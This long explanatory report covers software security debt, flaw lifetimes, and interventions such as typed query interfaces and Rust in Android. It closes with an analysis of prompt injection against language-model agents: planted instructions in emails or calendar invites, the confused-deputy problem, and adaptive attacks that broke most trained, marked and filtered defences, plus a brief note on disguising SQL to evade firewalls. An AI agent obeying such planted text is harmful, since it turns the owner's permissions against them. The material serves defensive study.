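| Years after the change | Systems in use | Flaws in use | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250,000 | 83,000 | 0.33 |
| 3.7 | 750,000 | 50,000 | 0.067 |
| 7.3 | 2,250,000 | 83,000 | 0.037 |

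The debt falls for 3.7 years as repairs and retirements remove old flaws. It then rises because new systems, though better protected, are numerous enough to add flaws faster than they are removed. By 7.3 years the debt has returned to its starting level, although a tester would find the flaw only a ninth as often.

Reports can rise even faster. If researchers report 5% of existing flaws each year at the start and 10% by the end, the yearly number of reports doubles over the same period. This is one way that SQL injection could be rare on tested websites and still rank near the top of MITRE's list. Nobody has measured the inputs for SQL injection, so the model doesn't prove that this happened. Comparing the model with CVE records would also require counting each product, rather than each installation, as a "system".

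### How long flaws stay in code

The repair rate is the best-documented input. For flaws in a product's code, it depends first on how quickly people find them. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for years. If so, finding and fixing flaws hardly reduces the number that remain. He saw no convincing decline in three of the four operating systems he examined. He estimated half-lives between ten months and 3.5 years, equivalent to removal rates of about 0.8 and 0.2 a year.

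Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), answered by looking more closely at OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. Rescorla's database did not reliably show when each flaw had entered the code, so they traced 140 flaws back through old versions by hand. They found that 87 (62%) were already there when the study period began in May 1998. After 7.5 years and 14 further releases, at least 61% of the code had not changed since then. The old code did not seem unusually bad, and its large share of the flaws was in line with its large share of the code.

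Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Half of those found took at least 2.6 years to find. A statistical model estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws by the end of the period, which implies an average removal rate of about 0.15 a year. However, the rate was not constant, and exponential models did not fit the data. The decline in reports could partly reflect less searching, since vulnerability reports don't record how many people looked or for how long.

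In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both programs became more secure with age, but newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code. The improvement therefore seems to come more from repair than from a lower f.

A much larger study gives a repair rate close to the one in the example. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) estimated lifetimes for 5,436 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects, from the change that introduced each flaw to the change that fixed it. They had reliable starting dates for 1,171 and estimated the rest from each project's version history. A single estimate could be wrong by years, but the errors mostly cancelled out in large groups.

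Flaws lasted 1,501 days on average, which corresponds to a removal rate of about 0.24 a year. The average ranged from about two years in the Chromium browser (a rate of 0.48) to almost nine years in Tcpdump, a program that records network traffic (0.12). A constant removal rate produces an exponential curve, which fitted 98% of the data well. Within Chromium, Firefox or the Linux kernel, the type of flaw made no significant difference to how long it lasted.

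The true repair rate is probably lower than 0.24, because the study covers only flaws that somebody eventually found and fixed. Growth in the number of new flaws also biases the estimate upward. If developers introduce more flaws every year, at a growth rate g, recent flaws are overrepresented among those being fixed, and the average age at repair is 1/(g + r + k) instead of 1/(r + k). If g were 0.1, for example, a measured rate of 0.24 would mean a true removal rate (r + k) of 0.14.

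This also affects how to interpret the study's finding that the average age of the flaws fixed each year rose by about 43 days per year. The rise could mean that developers are adding fewer flaws and working through the old ones, or that they are still adding flaws as fast as they fix them while the code gets older. Alexopoulos and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because the distribution of lifetimes stayed exponential. But if growth in new flaws slowed down, the average age would also rise and the distribution would again settle into an exponential shape, so their evidence is weaker than it seems.

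All 11 projects are written mainly in C or C++ and have active maintainers. A neglected shop website has different kinds of flaws, nobody is looking for them, and its repair rate could be close to zero.

### How quickly owners fix known flaws

Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) tracks flaws found in customers' code. The data covers 1.6 million applications, according to Cyentia Institute's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026). Half of the flaws are gone after 243 days, but the rest disappear much more slowly than a constant repair rate would predict.

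| Age of flaw | Still open (Veracode) | Constant rate with the same half-life | Half repaired at a rate of 2.5, half at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 243 days | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 year | 42% | 35% | 41% |
| 2 years | 28% | 12% | 28% |
| 5 years | 10% | 0.5% | 11% |

The last column is a rough fit to Veracode's figures. It assumes that owners fix half the flaws in about five months on average and the other half in more than three years. Other mixtures could also fit, but each would have to include some flaws that owners fix much more slowly than others.

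With two such groups in the example, the slow one would make up about 80% of the debt. Doubling the repair rate of the fast group would cut the debt by only 9%, compared with 24% for the slow group. A company that reports its median repair time can therefore improve that number for years without reducing its debt much.

Flaws in third-party code, for example, take a long time to fix. Veracode puts their half-life at 358 days. Repairs are slow partly because a program may depend on a library that depends on a second library, and updating the second can break the first or the program itself.

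Veracode uses "security debt" more narrowly, for known flaws left open for more than a year. By that definition, 49% of applications had security debt in 2026, up from 42% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of applications with any flaw fell slightly, from 80% to 78%.

Repair can also slow down when there is more to repair. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) tracks flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities across more than 10,000 organisations, counting each flaw on each machine as a separate case. In the latest yearly cycle, 35% of cases were still open 28 days after the flaw joined the list, compared with 27% the year before. After 364 days, 9% (about 47 million cases) were still open, up from 5.1%.

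In the Qualys data, owners closed 68% more cases than the year before, but the total number of cases grew by 78%, so the repair rate fell. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, sums up the data differently: "The engine did not slow. The load grew." He bases this on the median time from detection to repair, which stayed at nine days, but that median includes only the cases that owners closed. If every case had kept the same chance of repair, a larger load would not have changed the share still open after 28 days.

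The model's constant r therefore overstates repair when staff can handle only a limited number of repairs. If repairs in the example stayed at their initial level of about 17,000 a year, prevalence would climb from 0.33 towards 0.5, the level with no repair. Qualys sells products that automate repair, so it has an interest in showing that manual work can't keep up. Some of the growth in its caseload also comes from broader coverage of organisations' systems.

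Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which uses Qualys data, is consistent with this. Organisations fully fixed 26% of their known exploited flaws in 2025, down from 38%, and the median time to do so rose from 32 to 43 days. The sample included more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop. Verizon's median is longer than Qualys' nine days, probably because fully fixing a flaw means fixing it on every affected machine.

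These are also relatively favourable cases, since the flaws are on a government list and attackers are known to use them. Verizon found that outside suppliers took almost eight months to resolve half of the weak passwords and misconfigured permissions in their cloud accounts. There is no comparable survival curve for SQL injection in privately written websites.

### Attackers' choices and unequal harm

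Even an accurate S would be a poor guide to the number of breaches, because attackers don't pick flaws at random. Suppose criminals have time to break into 1,000 websites a month and 80,000 are vulnerable. Repairing half of them may not prevent any break-ins if the criminals can easily find another target.

Attackers may also exploit a flaw before defenders can repair it. Qualys examined 52 known exploited flaws with complete timelines and found that attackers had used half of them before public disclosure. Flaws with complete timelines tend to be prominent, so the share may be lower among others. When attackers exploit a flaw before disclosure, faster patching could limit later attacks but not prevent the earliest ones. Clop used a MOVEit flaw this way, and that single flaw exposed data from more than 2,700 organisations, which shows how much the harm can vary between flaws.

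The average harm per flaw can also change over time, and sources differ on whether it is rising or falling. In Veracode's data, the share of flaws rated both severe and likely to be exploited rose from 8.3% to 11.3% in a year. Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026) reports that the share of CVE records rated critical roughly halved as the number of records surged. Both trends may be real, because Veracode scans its customers' applications, while CVE records cover published flaws in products. Multiplying S by a fixed harm per flaw would miss either trend.

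### Forecasts of vulnerability counts

Most published vulnerability forecasts predict the number of new CVE records, not the number of flaws in use. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) issues one every year based on past records and publication trends. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) reports FIRST's median forecast for 2026 as 59,427, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673.

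Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, found that CVE records from January to April were 46.3% above FIRST's forecast, and he raised his projection for the year to 65,632. His comparison uses a full-year forecast of 43,757, not FIRST's published median of 59,427. His new projection is only about 10% above that median. That projection proved too low, since the count had passed 66,000 by September. Even at that pace, the year's total should stay within FIRST's interval, but the interval rules out very little because its upper bound is almost four times its lower bound.

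Gamblin attributes almost all of the excess to two organisations that greatly increased their reporting, not to less secure software. Éireann Leverett, who leads FIRST's forecasting team, likewise told SecurityBrief that people had become much better at finding flaws. A forecast of records can help database operators such as NIST plan how many analysts they need. It is less useful for planning repairs, and FIRST says that security teams which prioritise by exploitability should not need to grow in line with the total.

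In the model, the number of reports in a year is roughly the number of existing flaws multiplied by the share that researchers find that year. To separate the two factors, researchers would have to record how much effort they put into each search, including those that found nothing.

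## Which interventions removed flaws fastest?

Flaws were repaired fastest when makers could update their products without waiting for the owners. The largest documented reductions came from programming tools that reject unsafe code. These reductions took years, partly because the tools mainly protect new code and leave old code to ordinary repair. Some other interventions leave flaws in place but make them less harmful.

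### Libraries that write the query

Many programmers now rarely write SQL by hand, because they use a library that turns a call such as `User.find(name=name)` into a parameterised query. Web frameworks similarly escape a visitor's text so that the browser displays it instead of running it. Programmers get these protections without having to remember them, but most of the database libraries also accept raw strings, which most of the ChatGPT code flagged by Khanmohammadi and colleagues used.

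Comparing programming languages gives some idea of how much tools matter. *An Empirical Analysis of Input Validation Mechanisms in Web Applications and Languages* (Scholte et al., 2012) sorted almost 3,800 SQL injection reports by the language of the affected application and compared the result with each language's share of the web projects on open-source hosting sites. PHP accounted for 52% of the projects but almost 80% of the reports, while Java accounted for 10% of the projects and 0.5% of the reports. Relative to their shares of projects, PHP had about 30 times as many reports as Java.

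This gap probably came from how PHP programs used databases. If careless programmers or researchers' preference for examining PHP programs had caused it, PHP's share of cross-site scripting reports should also have exceeded its share of projects, but both were 52%. Java's standard database interface had offered prepared statements for years before PHP programmers could use them with MySQL. Java also makes programmers declare whether a value is a number or text, which is the difference Scholte and colleagues emphasise. The comparison cannot separate these possible causes, and its project counts cover only open-source software, while the reports also cover commercial products.

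PHP 7.0, released in December 2015, removed the old MySQL functions, which took a whole command as one string. Anyone who upgraded had to change every database call that used them, which was a good opportunity to add placeholders. But one of the replacements, `mysqli_query`, also accepts a joined string, so a programmer in a hurry could switch to it and keep the flaw. Sites that stayed on an older version of PHP were unaffected. There seems to be no count of SQL injection flaws before and after the removal, and any such count would also reflect the spread of PHP frameworks in the same years.

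### What automatic input checks would have stopped

Scholte and colleagues also examined 20 popular PHP applications with many SQL injection reports, and worked out what each of 248 vulnerable inputs should have contained. In 68% of cases it was a simple value, such as a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. Numbers alone made up 45%, because web programs use them to identify users, messages and blog posts. If the programs had accepted only digits in those inputs, an attacker could not have added a command. The search by number in rain.forest.puppy's phone directory had the same flaw.

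For cross-site scripting the figure was only 35%, because more of the vulnerable inputs were meant for free text, where a program can't reject much. Free text accounted for 7% of the SQL injection inputs, and most of the rest had a recognisable format, such as a web address or a username.

These percentages only estimate what checks could have prevented. Unlike the original programmers, the researchers knew where each flaw was and could look at the patch. A programmer who must remember to check 200 inputs will miss some, just as with placeholders. Scholte and colleagues therefore wanted languages and frameworks to apply the checks automatically. Of the 78 frameworks they examined, only 37 could check complex values such as email addresses, and 43% of those had no check for web addresses. In *Preventing Input Validation Vulnerabilities in Web Applications through Automated Type Analysis*,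 Scholte, Balzarotti and colleagues took up the idea of having software work out the type of each input.

Even a perfect input check has to accept apostrophes, which injection attacks can use, because names like O'Reilly contain them. Placeholders in parameterised queries protect those fields too, so input checks are more useful as a second safeguard than as a replacement.

### Google's query types

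Google made the unsafe way of building a query unavailable to most of its programmers. It did this with types, the labels that a programming language uses to distinguish, say, a number from a piece of text. The compiler, which turns source code into a working program, checks these labels before the program ever runs. In simplified form, a safe query looks like this:

```
query.append("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ");
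query.appendParameter(name);
```

The `append` function accepts only text that a programmer wrote in the source code. If someone writes `query.append("... name = '" + name + "'")`, the program won't compile, because the argument includes a visitor's text. This also solves the sorting problem, which placeholders cannot solve. The program can append either `"name"` or `"price"` depending on the visitor's choice, because both words are in the source code.

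Google's interfaces for web pages follow the same principle. Programmers can bypass the checks only in clearly labelled blocks of code. In comments to NIST, Google said that such blocks are very rare and that a specialist must review each one before the company accepts it.

According to Google's engineers, a large application such as Gmail typically had tens of cross-site scripting flaws a year around 2014. They put the 2024 number in the low single digits for all the applications built on the new frameworks combined. Some large services, including the Google Photos website, had never had one reported. Some of the remaining risk was in old components that nobody had converted yet. They also say that SQL injection had practically disappeared from Google's own code.

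Google pays outsiders to report flaws in its services, so the fall probably didn't happen because too few people were looking. But the figures are rounded, come from one company and aren't broken down by year, and the SQL injection claim has no starting count. Google also introduced browser protections during the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to the types alone.

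Other organisations would find this hard to copy in full. Google can require thousands of programmers to use the same tools, and a small security team maintains those tools for all of them. Nobody can impose such a rule on the freelancers who build websites for small shops. Those websites will get the same protection only if the popular free frameworks make it compulsory.

### Android's switch to safer languages

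Android, Google's phone operating system, has better measurements. Its most serious flaws used to be memory-safety errors, such as the out-of-bounds write described earlier. In C and C++, programmers must avoid these errors themselves, while the compiler for Rust, a newer language, rejects most code that could contain them. Around 2019 the Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code and left most of the old code in place.

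Google (2024) reports that memory-safety errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share dropped below 20% in 2025.

A share can also fall because other flaws become more common, so the absolute numbers matter. The Hacker News (2025) gives 223 memory-safety flaws for 2019. Google expected 36 for 2024, based on 27 by September. Dividing these numbers by the shares gives rough totals:

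```
2019:  223 / 0.76 = 293 flaws, including  70 of other types
2024:   36 / 0.24 = 150 flaws, including 114 of other types
```

Flaws of other types therefore rose by more than half, which helped lower the share of flaws that involved memory safety. But the number of memory-safety flaws also fell by 84%, and that accounts for most of the improvement.

Google's explanation is that people keep finding and fixing flaws in old code, so most of the risk comes from new code. Using the average flaw lifetime that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured, Google calculates that five-year-old code has 3.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. With the shorter average of about 2.5 years seen in Android and Chromium, the difference is 7.4 times. A team that writes new code in a safe language can therefore leave the old code alone apart from fixing bugs. In Google's simulation, vulnerabilities fell even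 while the amount of unsafe code grew.

Android's yearly reports of memory-safety flaws fell even faster than this argument predicts. If the team had added no new flaws after 2019, and flaws lasted 2.5 years on average, reports should have fallen from 223 to about 30 in five years. Google expected 36 in 2024, even though its Android programmers had added much more C++ than Rust from 2020 to 2022. Something else must have helped, unless flaws in Android last a much shorter time than Google thinks. Google suggests that its parallel work on making the unsafe code safer helped, and that work is the main confounder in this case.

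The argument also depends on someone repairing the old code. Android has a paid security team and many outside researchers looking for its flaws, but many small websites have neither. Even in well-maintained projects, the average lifetime that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured implies that half of the flaws last longer than about 2.8 years.

These objections apply less to the record of the Rust code itself. Google (2022) reported that Rust made up about 21% of the new low-level code in Android 13, and that nobody had found a memory-safety flaw in roughly 1.5 million lines of Rust. By late 2025 Android had about five million lines of Rust and one such flaw, which the team fixed before release. Vander Stoep compares this rate, 0.2 flaws per million lines, with about 1,000 per million in Android's older C and C++ code.

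The safer language probably explains most of the gap, although a rate based on a single flaw is very imprecise and the C and C++ code has had more time for its flaws to be found. If flaws take a few years to find, that delay might hide half of the flaws in the newer code or somewhat more, but it would have to hide 99.9% of them to explain the whole gap.

Rust did not slow the programmers down either. Vander Stoep reports that reviewers spent about 25% less time on Rust changes than on C++ changes, and that the team undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Many of the same people wrote in both languages, although they may have chosen Rust for different kinds of work. Programmers kept joining strings in SQL when the unsafe way was the easy one, but in Android the safe way now seems at least as easy.

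### Repairing what already exists

Automatic updates can remove flaws much faster than switching programming languages. After Deutsche Telekom repaired its routers this way, the Mirai botnet shrank within three months, although network operators may have helped by blocking its traffic. But an update can fix a flaw only after somebody has found it and written a patch.

Scanners help find flaws. Some search source code for risky patterns, while others, such as sqlmap, attack a running program. A related method, fuzzing, feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it crash. Google, which built several of the leading fuzzing tools, says that product teams need constant pressure to use them and fix the flaws they find, and that researchers still find vulnerabilities in code that has been extensively fuzzed.

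Language models have made finding flaws much faster. *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, an open letter from Akrites, a group of technology companies, says that finding a serious flaw in a major open-source project used to take an expert weeks and now takes a machine minutes. The signatories warn that the volunteers and companies who maintain these projects can't write patches fast enough. Another coalition, Athena, had processed more than 20,000 findings by June 2026 and developed just over 2,000 patches across 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026).

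Many findings are duplicates and one patch can fix several problems, so this doesn't mean that nine out of ten flaws were still open. But it fits the Qualys data, where owners closed more cases than before and still fell behind. If repair is the bottleneck, another scanner will find more flaws without much reducing the number left unfixed.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws, have a similar limitation. They also make before-and-after counts misleading, because a successful bounty attracts more researchers, which increases reports at first. Bounties don't help the owner of a forgotten website, who doesn't know there is anything to test.

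Faster repair would still prevent a lot of harm. A CISA review of fiscal years 2024 and 2025, described by Zorz, found that most compromises came from opportunistic criminals who scanned the internet for known vulnerabilities. In such cases a patch often exists before the attack, but nobody has installed it.

### Filters and other ways to limit the harm

A web application firewall checks requests before they reach a website and blocks those that look like attacks, such as a login request with a password containing `' OR 'a'='a`. The site's owner can install one in a day to protect a login form written in 2004, without finding the form's author or changing its code. The flaw remains but is harder to exploit.

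The filter checks text without access to the database, so it can misjudge how the database will interpret that text. An attacker can put a comment in the middle of an SQL keyword to keep the filter from detecting it. Scholte and colleagues found this trick in exploits from before 2010. sqlmap includes scripts that disguise its test strings automatically. A stricter filter catches more disguised attacks but also blocks harmless messages, such as posts on a forum where programmers discuss SQL.

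Security companies publish large counts of blocked attacks, but these counts are weak evidence of how many breaches the filters prevented. Most blocked requests probably went to sites without the flaw, where the attack would have failed anyway. A useful study would compare vulnerable sites with and without a filter, but good public data for this is hard to find.

Android is a clearer example of limiting harm. The single memory-safety flaw in its Rust code let a program write past the end of a block of memory. Android's memory allocator places protected areas around some large blocks, so the program would have crashed instead of corrupting other data. Vander Stoep says this made the flaw impossible to exploit, though only on devices that use this allocator. Google notes that such protections often slow products down, and that each team has to keep accepting the slowdown because the flaws remain.

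### Card rules, fines and disclosure

Rules can push companies to do any of these things, but it is hard to show that they have reduced SQL injection. The card industry's security standard requires audits, which should lead to repairs, but Heartland's audits missed the flaw that led to its breach. This failure shows that a certificate is a poor measure of how many flaws a company has. It does not prove that the standard is useless, because nobody hears about the breaches that audits prevent.

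Fines have been small compared with the other costs of a breach, as TalkTalk's was. If the prospect of those costs did not make the company look for its forgotten web pages, a somewhat larger fine probably would not have either.

Laws that require companies to disclose breaches are also hard to evaluate because they make more breaches public, so the recorded number can rise even if companies are becoming safer. Laws on device passwords avoid some of this difficulty by requiring a particular default, but nobody has yet compared devices sold before and after the laws took effect.

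### CISA's Secure by Design pledge

In May 2024 CISA asked software companies to sign a voluntary pledge to make progress on seven goals. These included wider use of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), fewer default passwords and the reduction of whole classes of vulnerability. SQL injection was an obvious class to target. The pledge began with 68 companies and had 367 by July 2026, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026). Bright Defense sells reviews of software suppliers, so it benefits if customers take the pledge seriously.

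Six months after the launch, The Record's *These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge* described what five companies had done. Amazon's cloud business said nearly 700,000 customers had turned on multi-factor authentication for the first time in the period since April 2024. Fortinet, which makes security products, had switched on automatic updates for its entry-level devices and said customers were installing more patches. Okta had completed three of the pledge's seven goals, and Sophos said it had met the core requirements of all seven. Microsoft had standardised its login technology to remove a class of authentication errors.

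These changes are useful but mostly concern logins and updates. None of the five companies gave counts of SQL injection or other coding flaws from before and after signing. Several were already doing much of what they promised. Amazon said it was "well aligned" with the pledge on the day it signed, and Fortinet had already removed default passwords. Without a comparison group of companies that did not sign, we can't tell how much the pledge changed.

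CISA could not tell either, because it does not enforce or verify the pledge, according to its *Secure by Design Progress Reports*, which in mid-2025 listed reports from only ten companies. CISA's Jack Cable told The Record that officials had also decided not to remove signatories that fell behind. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA originally wanted firmer commitments but that industry executives objected.

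The pledge still exists, but the people who ran it have left. Cable departed at the end of the Biden administration, and the two remaining leaders, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, announced their resignations in April 2025. When CISA released the 2025 Top 25 list with MITRE that December, it still described work on the listed weaknesses as integral to Secure by Design. But *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency was still recovering from major staff cuts.

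*Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (Zabierek and Lord, 2026) announced a non-profit that will measure software security and try to change software makers' incentives. In August 2026, more than 200 companies signed another voluntary letter. The opinion piece *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire* argues that customers will have to enforce the letter because it has no binding targets.

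### Do defaults work better than education?

Many security engineers believe that safe defaults work and that education doesn't. The history of SQL injection gives this view some support, since reports of the flaw had not fallen by 2009, after a decade of published advice. In 2007 MITRE proposed the term "unforgivable" for well-documented mistakes that are obvious to attack and trivial to exploit. CISA found in a review that three of today's ten most common types of weakness would already have been unforgivable by that standard two decades ago, and it blames the culture of software companies.

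Culture seems to be only part of the problem. If an application has 200 queries and its programmers get each one right 99% of the time, the chance that all 200 are safe is about 13% (0.99^200), assuming the mistakes are independent. If training halved the rate of mistakes, the chance would rise to 37%, so almost two-thirds of such applications would still have at least one flaw. An interface that rejects queries built by joining strings removes the need for programmers to get 200 decisions right.

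The comparison is less fair to education than it looks. Most of the popular database textbooks did not mention SQL injection, and many web tutorials taught vulnerable code, so many programmers were never properly taught to avoid the flaw. We also don't know how many more flaws there would have been without the published lists and warnings. And somebody has to understand the flaw well enough to build the safe interface, so Google's defaults are partly a product of its specialists' training.

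Some safer defaults also failed. Tens of thousands of MongoDB databases remained open despite a safer configuration file, and Amazon's block on public buckets had no clear effect on the share that were public. In both cases, people could keep an old setup or change the setting. Google's query types and the Rust compiler give programmers much less opportunity to do either.

In the most direct comparison, described by Scholte and colleagues, Finifter and Wagner examined only nine applications, which different teams had built to the same specification. They found no relationship between the programming tools and overall security. But automatic protection in a framework did better than manual protection against forged requests, broken login sessions and insecure password storage. With so few applications, differences in the teams' skill could easily hide or imitate an effect of the tools.

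The evidence suggests that protection programmers can't easily skip has worked better than advice, but a default they can ignore may work no better. A proper test would give similar teams either training or an enforced interface, have them build the same applications, and compare the number of flaws.

The table compares the interventions by how soon an effect became visible and how good the evidence is.

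| Intervention | What it changes | Time to a visible effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic updates by the maker | Repair of old systems | Up to three months (Mirai's routers) | Moderate; network operators may also have blocked traffic |
| Safer languages for new code | New systems | About three years (Android) | Strong, although work on the old code helped |
| Types that reject unsafe queries and pages | New systems, and old code once converted | Within ten years (Google) | Fairly strong, but from one company's rounded figures |
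| Libraries that parameterise by default | New systems | Unknown | Moderate, from differences between languages |
| Automatic input checks | New systems | Unknown | Moderate for what they could stop, with no before-and-after data |
| Removal of PHP's old database functions | New systems, and old ones that upgrade | Unknown | Very weak |
| Scanners and bug bounties | Repair of old systems | Months for individual patches, unknown for the total debt | Weak |
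| Filters in front of websites | Harm per flaw | Days for simple attacks | Weak |
| Card rules, fines and breach disclosure | Potentially all of these | Unknown | Weak |
| CISA's pledge | Mostly logins and updates | Six months, according to signatories | Weak, with no comparison group |
| Published lists and training | Mainly new systems | No fall in SQL injection reports after ten years | Weak |

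## Does prompt injection have a fix like the parameterised query?

No defence yet makes a language model treat outside text purely as data, the way a parameterised query makes a database treat user input. Ordinary software around the model can limit what it can do after an injection succeeds, and some of those limits are firm. But they control the agent's actions better than the text it writes, and they often make the agent less useful.

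### Why a model has no prepared statement

David C bases his argument on how the two technologies process text. A database handles instructions and data differently, so it can parse the command before it receives any values. A language model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. When a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, the instruction and the CV are both part of that text, and the model processes them in the same way.

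A model also has no stage at which its instructions become fixed. Every new token depends on the whole conversation, so a sentence in the CV can change how the model responds to an earlier instruction. A developer can put labels around the CV to mark it as data, but the model processes those labels as text too.

This argument applies to today's models. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by Zverev and colleagues in which current models did not reliably separate instructions from data, and neither better prompts nor further training solved the problem. Someone may yet build a model that separates them reliably, and David C claims only that a complete fix may never come. Even without that separation, a model can learn to ignore almost all planted instructions, but it is not guaranteed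 to ignore every one.

### The confused deputy

David C suggests that developers treat the model as a confused deputy rather than think of prompt injection as a kind of code injection. "Confused deputy" is an old term for a program that uses its authority to carry out a request from someone who has less.

Suppose an office print server can read every file on the network. A junior employee who isn't allowed to open the payroll file asks the server to print it, and the server does. The usual fix is to have the server check whether the person asking is allowed to read the file. The Capital One theft worked similarly, because outsiders could not reach the credential service but the bank's web application could.

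An agent that reads a stranger's email still has its owner's permission to open files and send messages. The print server's fix would work here only if the agent could identify who asked for each action. It can't do so reliably, because the model processes the owner's request and the stranger's email as one text. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises developers to assume that a successful attacker can use every tool the model can use. He thinks a language model may be unsuitable for a system that can't tolerate that risk.

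He also recommends a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that had opened a stranger's email could not then read its owner's files or forward the owner's password-reset messages. It also couldn't look up an order to answer a customer's question, which may be what the owner wanted it to do.

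### The case for separation outside the model

Narisetty and colleagues are more optimistic. They regard prompt injection as the latest of several flaws, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting, in which commands and data share one channel. In their account, structurally separating the two worked where trying to recognise malicious input had failed. They compare this to telephone networks, which once sent control tones over the same line as callers' voices, allowing callers to forge the tones. The industry later moved the signals to a separate channel.

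On this view, agents need a similar separation, and ordinary software outside the model can provide it by deciding which actions to allow. The researchers work at LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on this principle, so they have an interest in its success.

Narisetty and colleagues accept that nobody can enforce the boundary inside the model, and David C recommends safeguards outside it. The two sides differ mainly on how close such safeguards can come to a cure. A parameterised query stops values from becoming commands and still lets the program do almost everything it was meant to do. To judge a defence for agents by that standard, we need to know how often attacks still succeed and how many tasks the agent can still complete.

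### Training, marking and filtering

Many defences try to make the model itself ignore planted instructions. StruQ, short for "structured queries", puts the developer's instruction and the data in separate marked sections, then trains the model on examples in which the correct answer ignores any instruction in the data. SecAlign and its successor MetaSecAlign train the model to prefer answers that follow the original instruction over ones that follow a planted instruction.

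Other defences leave the model unchanged. Spotlighting uses markers to set trusted text apart from the rest, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. A filter is a separate, usually small model that scans text for signs of an attack and blocks anything suspicious.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who could adapt to each one. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. Ten of the defences were for prompt injection and two for jailbreaking. Most had seemed almost perfect in their original tests, which used fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones.

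The researchers searched for attacks in several ways. In one, they trained a language model to write attacks and rewarded it for those that worked. In another, a model varied the most successful attacks from each round. More than 500 people also looked for attacks in an online competition. The researchers did not try to limit the attackers' computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power it would take.

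| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Marks trusted text or repeats the request | Over 95% for both |
| StruQ | Trains the model | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Every case tested |
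| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

MetaSecAlign reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a standard test in which agents do simulated office, banking and messaging tasks while reading planted instructions. Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1% for AgentDojo's static attacks against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching.

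Each rate in the table describes an attacker who could try again and improve, so the high rates don't mean that nine out of ten ordinary attacks would work. Attackers facing filters could also see each filter's confidence score, which a real product might hide. The tests differed between defences, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences. In the StruQ test, for example, the attacker only had to make the model produce a set phrase, not carry out a harmful action.

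But the defences also failed against people in the competition, who had only limited feedback. In a selected set of scenarios, they collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69% for the automated search. Other researchers have also broken the trained models. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests by Jia and colleagues in which adaptive attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against StruQ on one set of tasks. Against SecAlign, they succeeded 88% of the time on the same set and 46% on another.

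Training and marking are therefore more like escaping quotation marks than using a parameterised query, except that escaping works every time if the programmer gets the rules right. Filters closely resemble web application firewalls. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, although stricter filters also block more harmless text.

David C is especially wary of lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. Damianakis and Psounis calculate in *SoK* (2026) that around 10^250 different texts of 50 tokens are possible. Most are gibberish, but nobody could list the dangerous ones.

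### One email task in CaMeL

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich assumed that an attacker will sometimes mislead a model, and designed CaMeL to limit the consequences. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this kind of design with the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, John Doe.

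A planning model first reads the request, without seeing the calendar, and writes a short program. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```
events  = read_calendar("today")
summary = ask_reader("List these events by time", events)
send_email(to = "john.doe@company.com", body = summary)
```

Ordinary software then runs the program. The first line fetches the events, which may include an invitation from a stranger that contains a planted instruction. The second line gives the events to another model, the reader, which has no tools and can only return text. The software stores that text under the name `summary` without showing it to the planning model. The last line sends the email.

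The planted instruction can mislead the reader, but the reader can't send an email or open a file. The planning model could do more damage, but it never receives the instruction. It finished the program before the calendar was opened, so the stranger can't add a fourth line or change the address in the third. In this respect CaMeL closely resembles a parameterised query.

However, the stranger can still affect the email's content, for example by making the reader leave out a meeting. SQL placeholders have a similar limitation, because they don't check whether an order number a visitor types belongs to that visitor.

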